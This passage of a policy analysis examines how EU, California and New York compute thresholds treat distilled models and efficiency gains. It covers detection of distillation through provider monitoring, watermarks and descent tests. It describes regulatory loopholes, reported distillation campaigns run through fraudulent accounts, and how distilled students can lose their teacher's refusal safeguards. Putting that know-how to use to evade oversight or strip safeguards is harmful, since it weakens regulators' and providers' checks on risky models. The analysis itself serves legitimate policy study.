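gap = sum over all tokens of q × log(q / p)

Training adjusts the student's parameters to shrink this gap. Developers often combine it with the ordinary prediction loss, as Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, did:

total loss = (1 − α) × prediction loss + α × gap

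With α at 0 this is ordinary training, and with α at 1 the student learns only from the teacher.

To train a model to match a teacher's probabilities, a developer needs those probabilities for many tokens at every point in the text. This usually requires having the teacher's parameters, because commercial services return few probabilities or none. Probabilities for part of the vocabulary are enough. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of small models that learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher of the previous generation, using only the 32 highest-scoring tokens at each point, which saved storage and bandwidth.

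In the other form of distillation, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as if it were ordinary data. The student gets only the tokens in that text, not the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives, so it learns less from each token. But the developer needs only an account that lets it send questions and read the answers. If the teacher is a reasoning model and its provider displays the reasoning, the student can also train on it.

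To distill a model, the developer has to run the teacher as well as train the student. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training it, so a teacher three times the student's size adds about as much computation as the student's training, and a larger one adds more.

### How much computation the student saves

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, carried out one of the largest controlled studies of probability matching. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Their cost formula, slightly simplified, has three parts:

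- training the student: 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- running the teacher: 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- training the teacher: 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

If a good teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Ordinary training catches up once the computation passes a level that grows with the student's size. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and uses it for only one student, ordinary training always gives a better student, as Busbridge and colleagues say one should expect. Distillation saves computation when somebody else has trained the teacher, or when the computation used to train it is spread across many students.

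The paper gives no single figure for the saving, but Lu and Liu's results allow a rough estimate. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of data (10 to 300 billion tokens). They then used each teacher to distil a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and compared it with an identical model trained without a teacher. One of the better teachers, with 8 billion parameters and trained on 80 billion tokens, improved the student's fit to unseen text from the same source by 4.3%, its fit to other kinds of text by 7.6% and its accuracy on 15 tests by 3.9%.

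Lu and Liu also trained ordinary models of the student's size on more data. Based on interpolation between their scores, the distilled student did about as well as an ordinary model would have done with 70 to 80 billion tokens. Distillation therefore reduced the student's own training computation by about 30% to 40%. But running the teacher took 8 × 10^20 operations, more than the 5.1 × 10^20 for training the student. The combined computation would have been enough to train an ordinary model on 128 billion tokens, and the ordinary model was already ahead on all three measures at 100 billion. Distillation used computation more efficiently with a smaller teacher, which was the same size as the student but trained for longer. Including the computation for running this teacher, the saving was close to nothing on one measure and about a sixth on the other two.

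Distillation has much larger effects on reasoning, where the student is already capable and needs a particular skill. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported two experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition to 47%. Training the same base model on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1, raised it to 73%. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, or less than a thousandth of the computation used to pre-train the model.

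Alibaba's researchers reported later that year that distilling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 1,800 chip hours, against 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and gave a better score on the same competition. In this version of distillation, the student wrote the answers and a larger model supplied the probabilities. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak, even the reinforcement learning used only 1% to 2% as much computation as pre-training. Distillation therefore cut the computation needed to teach a valuable skill about tenfold, but hardly changed the total that a compute threshold measures.

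Older examples often suggest bigger savings. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. But BERT was tiny by current standards, and the 3% is relative to BERT's training computation, not to the computation needed to train an equally good small model from scratch.

### What does not carry over

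A student with limited capacity can't absorb everything its teacher has learned. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it well, an effect they call the capacity gap. Similarly, Lu and Liu's largest and longest-trained teacher raised the student's test accuracy by 2.8%, while a teacher the student's own size, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, raised it by 4.3%. A regulator therefore can't infer a student's abilities from its teacher's.

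Even a weaker teacher can help a student model. One with less than half the student's parameters, trained on less data, improved the student's test accuracy by 1.3%. The gain is small and test scores are noisy, but the result undermines the assumption that a legally significant student must have had a legally significant teacher.

In Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law, a student that learns only from its teacher approaches the teacher's level as its size and data grow without limit. A student of limited size can sometimes outperform its teacher, but distillation is a poor way to advance far beyond the best existing model. Somebody generally has to train that model first, and it will probably be above the threshold. The student also learns only from the behaviour in its training data. If the developer collects only worked solutions to programming problems, the student has no examples of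 the teacher refusing a dangerous request. The student can gain the programming skill without the safeguards that the law required of the teacher's provider.

### What European law counts

Under the European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, a developer counts the compute used to train the student and to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The count includes synthetic data that the developer later discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

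Take a student with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 400 billion:

- training the student: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP
- writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. If the developer discards nine samples out of ten, the teacher must generate 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total rises to about 1.7 × 10^25, and the student is presumed to pose systemic risk. The total crosses the threshold when the developer keeps less than about 17% of what the teacher generates, although the student's own training is the same in every case.

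An inspector would have to check how much text the teacher model generated, not just how much the student model was trained on. Discarded text doesn't appear in the final training data, but the chips that generated it leave usage records. The developer might argue that the discarded text came from a failed experiment, which the guidelines exclude. A reasonable test is whether the job that generated the discarded text also generated text that the developer used.

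A developer can also remove the compute used to generate the teacher's text from the total by publishing that text. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet. That reason applies to text a developer collects, but the exclusion as written also covers text a developer generates and publishes itself. In the example, publication would reduce the total from 1.7 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^23 if the exclusion also covers the discarded samples. Publication would also give competitors valuable data, which should discourage most firms. The Commission could close the gap by limiting the exclusion to data that somebody else generated.

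The guidelines don't specifically mention a teacher that supplies probabilities instead of generating text. Their general rule covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the natural reading is that running the teacher counts. In the example, scoring 2 trillion tokens of existing text takes the same 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP as generating them.

When a developer uses another company's model as the teacher, it can be hard to calculate how much computation the teacher used. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher for phi-4, a small model. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training phi-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so an outside customer using it this way would have to guess the amount of computation. The Commission could ask large providers for their models' average computation per token,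 confidentially if necessary, and use it to check their customers' estimates.

Whether the teacher's training counts toward the student's compute is less settled than the list of exclusions suggests. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the original's computation must be taken into account for distilled versions of a general-purpose model (one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP). This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which for general-purpose models counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The annex counts more kinds of computation for systemic risk, but even there it expressly excludes the teacher's training.

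DLA Piper's reading does fit a student that starts from some of its teacher's parameters, because the annex tells providers to include the computation behind any parameters they reuse. DistilBERT's developers, for instance, copied every second layer of the teacher before distilling. The rule doesn't cover a student that starts from random parameters, even if it ends up with the same abilities.

Arguably, a company's own distilled models are also versions of their teacher. The European Commission interprets "model" broadly because, it says, techniques such as distillation make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under that interpretation, anything a provider develops from a large pre-training run belongs to the same model. If that includes students, a company with a covered teacher would owe the same duties for each student it distils. But the annex excludes the teacher's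 training from the student's total, which would be pointless if the two were always one model.

Providers can raise such questions with the Commission's AI Office. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August 2026. But private answers won't help a competitor or a court, so the next edition of the guidelines should address the point.

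### New York's distillation clause

California's SB 53 leaves out even more. It counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. Under the ordinary meaning of those words, the example comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, however much text the teacher model generated and the developer discarded. The statute says the total "shall include" the listed activities, so a court could add others, but a developer would have a strong argument that generating training data isn't part of a training run.

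The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, explicitly covered distilled models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model, if the compute used to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

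At the chip prices and utilisation assumed earlier, $5 million pays for about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause set a second threshold at roughly 3% of the main one. The bill counted only the cost of the final training run, which excluded the cost of generating training text with the teacher. The 70-billion-parameter student would have cost about $1.5 million to train and fallen outside the clause, even if its teacher had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

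The clause would also have left out most outside firms. The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have produced a frontier model but owed no duties for it. The clause would mainly have stopped large laboratories from treating their own smaller models as exempt.

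Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Many people expected the distillation clause to remain. National Law Review's analysis *New York's RAISE Act* (2 January 2026) included it among the provisions companies should prepare for.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March, repealed and replaced the whole article, removing the distillation clause, the definition of distillation and the $5 million figure. The new text defines a frontier model only as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its rules for counting operations follow California's and don't mention teacher models or synthetic data.

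The legislature seems to have dropped the clause as part of a general alignment with California. Hochul complained in her memorandum, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the original bill as a whole imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes changes to the revenue test, the penalties and the starting date, but doesn't mention distillation. A compliance officer working from a summary written before March could easily believe that the clause still applies.

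The amended law lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules to implement it and consider additional reporting requirements. The office might be able to require large developers to disclose which smaller models they distilled from a frontier model. It would have a harder time classifying those smaller models as frontier models, because the statute defines that term by the number of operations used in training.

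A laboratory that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer under the California and New York laws, even if it never releases the teacher. If the laboratory is large enough, it must also report to New York on risks from using the teacher internally. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a distilled student model below the threshold, even though the student may be the only model the public uses.

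### Two proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos suggested two ways to cover distilled models. A law could apply to every distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the teacher is unreleased. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models by a factor equal to the computation that distillation saves. They put this factor at up to ten. A factor of ten would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

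The table shows how the existing and proposed rules would apply to the 70-billion-parameter student if its teacher were a model like Llama 3.1 405B. That model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Student's training and private text: 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the threshold; above it if nine in ten samples are discarded |
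| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Student's training: 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Below the threshold |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Teacher above 10^26 FLOP and student's training over $5 million | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: covered teacher | Whether the teacher is above the threshold | Covered in the EU, not in the US |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: factor of ten | Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the EU, 10^25 in the US | Covered in the EU, not in the US |

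The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. Some of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples compare the student's size with the teacher's. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's computation. A smaller model takes less computation to train with or without a teacher, so these ratios show a saving only if the student is as good as the teacher. Other examples, such as game-playing programs that learned in about a tenth of the usual number of steps, come from reinforcement learning.

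In the fairest comparison in their paper, between distilled and ordinary models with the same performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation, a factor of 2.5. Lu and Liu's results imply a factor of about 1.5, before counting the computation used to run the teacher. To offset what distillation saves in reaching a given level of general ability, a lawmaker could reasonably divide the threshold by two or three. Dividing by ten would guard against larger savings at a scale that nobody has tested publicly. It would still not catch models like those in the reasoning experiments, which gained a skill with less than a hundredth of the base model's computation.

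The lower threshold would also need a rule about how much distillation triggers it. Many models now train on some text that another model wrote, if only because the internet contains so much of it. Without a minimum share of such text, the lower threshold would apply to nearly every developer and in practice replace the higher one.

A rule based on the teacher model avoids having to estimate how much compute distillation saves, but it also needs a minimum. Without one, it would cover a student model with a few million parameters trained on a thousand answers from a large model. New York's original clause included two possible limits, a minimum cost and a requirement of similar capabilities. The capability requirement is closer to what a regulator cares about, but someone has to test both models to find out whether the law applies.

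A developer must also be able to find out whether its model's teacher is covered. In the EU, providers notify the Commission of models above the threshold, so the Commission could publish a list for other developers to consult. The rule would also have to count every earlier teacher in the chain. Otherwise, a covered model could teach a student below the threshold, and that student could teach a third model. The third model would fall outside the rule because its immediate teacher isn't covered.

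Lawmakers could instead add the teacher's training computation to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues' result supports this, because a distilled model whose combined total is below the threshold should be no better than an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. But the teacher's computation would count in full toward every student's total, so this rule would also need a minimum to exclude very weak students. In practice, it would cover much the same models as a rule based on the teacher.

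### Detecting distillation through a provider's service

A rule about teacher models works only if someone can establish which teacher a student model had. When the teacher is available only through its provider's service, the provider can look for suspicious use, such as many accounts asking similar questions in a pattern that suits training better than ordinary work.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found three such campaigns, which it attributed to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By its account, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic based the attributions on network addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. It gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how often these methods would lead it to accuse an innocent customer. OpenAI made a similar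 accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier suspicion of this kind in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on synthetic data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Training on such pages can make one model resemble another, so a resemblance is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign. It would not explain fraudulent accounts, if they existed.

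If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens. Generating them with a 400-billion-parameter teacher and training a 70-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the European threshold. Campaigns like these can transfer valuable skills, but they use so little compute that counting all of it would rarely put a student over the threshold.

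Identity checks would make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but they would also delay all honest customers and reduce their privacy. They are weakest where a legitimate customer resells access, because the provider then knows who the reseller is but not who is asking the questions. The provider can limit the damage by restricting the volume of requests or hiding the model's reasoning, but both measures make the service less useful.

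### Watermarks and tests of descent

A provider can also watermark its model's text by slightly favouring certain tokens according to a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a statistical test can find it. A student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same bias. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a test could detect this when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. That figure applies when the tester can examine the suspect model's parameters, and detection is harder through an ordinary account.

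Watermarks must be in the teacher's text before distillation, and they don't always survive it. In 2025, Leyi Pan and colleagues found that rewriting the text before training could keep the student from inheriting the watermark while preserving most of what it learned. Failing to detect a watermark therefore proves little, though detecting one is strong evidence that the student trained on the marked text, either directly or through the web.

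If there is no watermark, an investigator can compare the models' answers. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tested whether one model descended from another by checking whether the two chose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs their test identified were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. But these were mainly fine-tuned models, which inherit their ancestor's parameters. A distilled student may have a different design and starting parameters, so a regulator shouldn't assume the same error rates. Such a test can justify a request for records, but it would be risky to base a fine on it alone.

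### Teachers with published parameters

None of the provider's checks works if the teacher's parameters are public. A developer can download the model and run it on its own or rented chips, without an account and without sending the provider any requests to count, limit or trace. The developer can also read the teacher's full output probabilities and turn off any watermark that a separate program adds to the text.

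Published models are also cheaper than commercial services for large-scale distillation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, buying 2 trillion tokens would cost $20 million. Generating them with a downloaded 400-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.8 million in chip rental at 40% utilisation, or several times that at the lower utilisation common in text generation. A developer that wanted enough text to train a whole model would therefore have a financial reason to avoid commercial services, even if nobody was monitoring them.

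An enforcer then has to look at the student's developer. The chips that run the teacher appear in a cloud company's usage records like any others. In the example, running the teacher takes about twice as much computation as training the student, or 19 times as much if the developer discards nine samples in ten. The developer's own files should show which model wrote the training data and how much of it. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which the Commission can compare with those files. Checking these records costs far less than testing models for similarities that suggest one was distilled from another, but the Commission would need a reason to investigate a developer that reports a total below the threshold.

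## Adjusting the threshold as training becomes more efficient

Even a law that counted the operations in every stage of training and every teacher model would not account for developers getting more capability from each operation. Whoever maintains the threshold has to decide whether to change it, in which direction and how often. Those decisions depend on how fast training methods improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

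### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If the methods of 2026 need a third of the operations that the methods of 2025 needed for the same result, a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 terms. The actual count is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the model is as good as one that would have needed well over 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

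No instrument measures the efficiency gain, so researchers infer it from the results of many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known test results, numbers of parameters (N) and amounts of training data (D). They began with the Chinchilla scaling law, leaving out its fixed floor because their data couldn't pin it down:

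loss ≈ A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Better methods are then assumed to make each parameter and each token worth a fixed percentage more every year. Because training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (N × D), the growth rates of "effective parameters" and "effective data" add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

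By this estimate, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, usually rounded to three. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in early 2029 and 10^24 about two years later.

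### Newer and faster estimates

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, and then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

k measures how much models improve with more computation when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for the same performance therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

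The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold annual gain in training efficiency, while the Llama 3.1 family implies a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how much less computation other developers need each year to reproduce an existing capability. For a range of scores on a broad index of benchmarks, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached each score so far and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two models. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold decline over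 the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Critics replied that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to run time, both of which would exaggerate the saving. Scher's figure also includes savings from distillation, which Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude by dropping distilled models. Including those savings makes sense for a regulator, because if a dangerous capability first appears above the threshold, the regulator needs to know how soon somebody can reproduce it below the threshold by any means.

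One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate has since revised it upwards. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from early 2026, the researcher guesses that the efficiency of all training grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and adds that the guess might be different on another day. The researcher also concedes a serious objection to the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

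Other estimates have stayed close to the old one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a calculation of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates all treat the efficiency gain as the same for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models with and without particular improvements. The baseline was the LSTM, the standard design for language models before the Transformer, which nearly all current ones use. Together, the improvements tested reduced the compute that small models needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from each improvement gives 21.7, so the gains partly overlap.

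However, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla researchers' better balance between parameters and data, and the benefits of both depend on the size of the run. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold.

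The 2023 figure is extrapolated to about 100,000 times more compute than the LSTM experiments used. Those experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the largest experiments of any kind used about 10^18. The study also covers methods only up to 2023 and didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the recent gains. But Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar pattern when they trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Some improvements helped at both sizes and together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others made the smaller model worse and gave no net gain on the larger one.

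If efficiency improves most for large training runs, it will mainly help well-funded developers just below a threshold. A developer using 9 × 10^24 FLOP would benefit almost as much as one using slightly more than 10^25, while a university group using 10^20 would see gains far below the headline rate. The table shows how long it would take, under each estimate, for the computation needed for a given capability to fall by 90%.

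| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed pre-training gains, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.3 years |
| Scher | Reproducing existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 7 to 10 months |
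| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1 year |

### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the richest developers also advance. By the time smaller firms reach a capability, the leaders have usually moved on to the next one.

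Pilz and colleagues combine better methods with cheaper hardware, but the two affect a compute threshold differently. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^25 operations, so more models exceed the threshold. With better methods, a developer can train a more capable model while staying below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations for example.

If a leading developer uses four times as much computation every year while training methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. A developer that stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, gains only ninefold in those two years and falls further behind. But its model is then as good as one that would have taken 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, about eight times the threshold.

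The leaders will therefore probably encounter most new dangerous capabilities first, which is a good reason to keep a threshold near the top. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for policymakers by Heim and Pilz, calls the time before others can reproduce such a capability a "critical period". Governments can use it to prepare, for example by using the leaders' models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Heim and Pilz warn that such preparation may not work in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence. If the capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and the next group of developers can afford 10^25, the critical period lasts about two years at the 2024 rate but less than one at Scher's.

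The model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers have the same methods and that each uses only models it trained itself. Leaders who spend more or keep their methods secret lengthen the critical period, while a leader who publishes a model's parameters ends the period at once. The leaders' advantage also matters less for tasks with a performance ceiling. Once a model can give adequate help with a particular attack, it remains just as dangerous when a competitor has a better one.

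Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that efficiency is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute in competition with the best current models. Leading labs can also copy published methods, and distillation probably narrows the gap only severalfold. A firm that kept its training runs far smaller than its rivals' to avoid regulation would therefore usually fall behind the frontier, though it could still match the leading models of a year or two earlier.

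### What a fixed number covers and misses

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known capable model below the European threshold. It activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Sanderson and colleagues note that training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At 40% utilisation, that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, also below the threshold.

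Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than eleven times as much as DeepSeek's model, and performed about as well or worse. The European rule presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk but doesn't presume the same of DeepSeek's model. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency advantage, because Llama 3.1 uses all its parameters for every token and some researchers consider it inefficient for its time. But a regulator concerned with what a model can do has little reason to treat the two differently.

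DeepSeek's later models continued the pattern. V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 15% more than V3. It scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used, on which no model with a reliable compute estimate had reached 45 before February 2025. In the discussion of Scher's article, one critic forecast that somebody would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by September 2026, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Scher thought this quite likely. At the prices assumed earlier, such a run would cost about half a million dollars in chip rental, and its compute would be 3% of the European threshold.

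Meanwhile, the number of models above any fixed line rises quickly. Only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, while developers released over 40 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. The same is now happening at higher levels. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP to grow each year. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, up from a few in 2025, and thinks this could make 10^26, the American figure, hard to use as a regulatory threshold.

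Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that this mismatch makes compute a poor measure of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing based on her essay, points out that better data, fine-tuning and new designs all improve models without much more computation. It warns that developers will try to stay below the threshold instead of reducing risks. It gives the example of Falcon 180B, which performs worse than Llama 3 8B despite having 22 times as many parameters. However, Falcon used only about five times as much computation, because Llama trained on about four times as much text, according to their developers' figures.

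Cohere also objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but that objection is out of date because a growing number of models now do. As a developer, Cohere has a commercial interest in where regulators set the thresholds, but its main evidence doesn't depend on that interest.

Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold is only a first filter, but that doesn't help with DeepSeek-V3, which the filter misses. Hooker's criticism is therefore a stronger argument against keeping the threshold fixed than against having one. Cohere itself accepts that measuring compute has practical advantages, and it recommends "dynamic rather than static thresholds".

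### Why chip records don't show a better method

Two runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, one using 2024 methods and the other 2026 methods, can use the same chips for the same time and draw the same power. The newer methods improve the program and the data, which a cloud company's records don't contain. Some improvements also make the records misleading. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training without changing the number of operations that count toward the threshold. If such techniques raise utilisation from 40% to 50%, an inspector who still assumes 40% will underestimate the computation by a fifth.

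An outsider can instead use a model's abilities to judge whether it is likely to exceed the threshold. To find large models with unknown compute, Epoch AI looked for those that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This worked reasonably well while good scores required large training runs. As methods improve, more models with such scores will be below the threshold, so a regulator using this technique would raise more false alarms.

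Watching research laboratories for new methods wouldn't help much either, because much of the research needs little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation needed to develop each from the original publications. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 (2019) would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those nine needed many chips for a short test.

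The published experiments behind the Transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation would perform in 28 hours for about $70. To detect work on this scale, regulators would have to monitor nearly every computer science department in the world.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, secret work inside companies and later tests at full scale, so developing these methods took more computation than the study counts. Henry Josephson, a co-author of Sanderson and colleagues' study, argues by contrast in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. Both findings can hold if an idea can be tried with little computation but needs much more to validate. Barnett also found that the computation used to develop each improvement was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding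 improvements that needed almost no operations. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and caps at that level might slow progress.

Even the large validation runs would look like ordinary experiments to an enforcer. Because the European Commission doesn't count compute used for research that yields only knowledge, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to find a better method, train the final model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and truthfully report the smaller number.

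### Five ways to set the number

As training becomes more efficient, a rule-maker has to choose between two aims. The threshold should rise with the largest runs if the aim is to keep watching the developers most likely to find new dangers, but it should fall if the aim is to keep covering a capability that is already known to be dangerous and now takes less compute to reach.

| Choice | Who is covered | Who must decide | How it goes wrong |
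|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the number | More large models every year | Nobody | Routine models fill the regulator's list while capable ones below it go unseen |
| Lower it | Developers who reproduce known capabilities cheaply | The Commission in the EU; Congress under the FRONTIER Act bill | The rule spreads to hundreds of models and then to small firms |
| Raise it | Only the largest runs | The Commission, or the Under Secretary of Commerce under the bill | Models drop out although their risks are unchanged |
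| Tie it to the largest run | About 15 new models a year | The legislature once, then a regulator who establishes the largest run | One developer's run changes everybody else's duties |
| Adjust it by measured efficiency | Models with similar effective compute | A regulator with a technical body to do the measuring | The measurements disagree too much |

Keeping the threshold fixed lets a developer planning a months-long training run know whether the law will apply. It also costs nothing to administer at first, though the cost of supervising several hundred models comes later.

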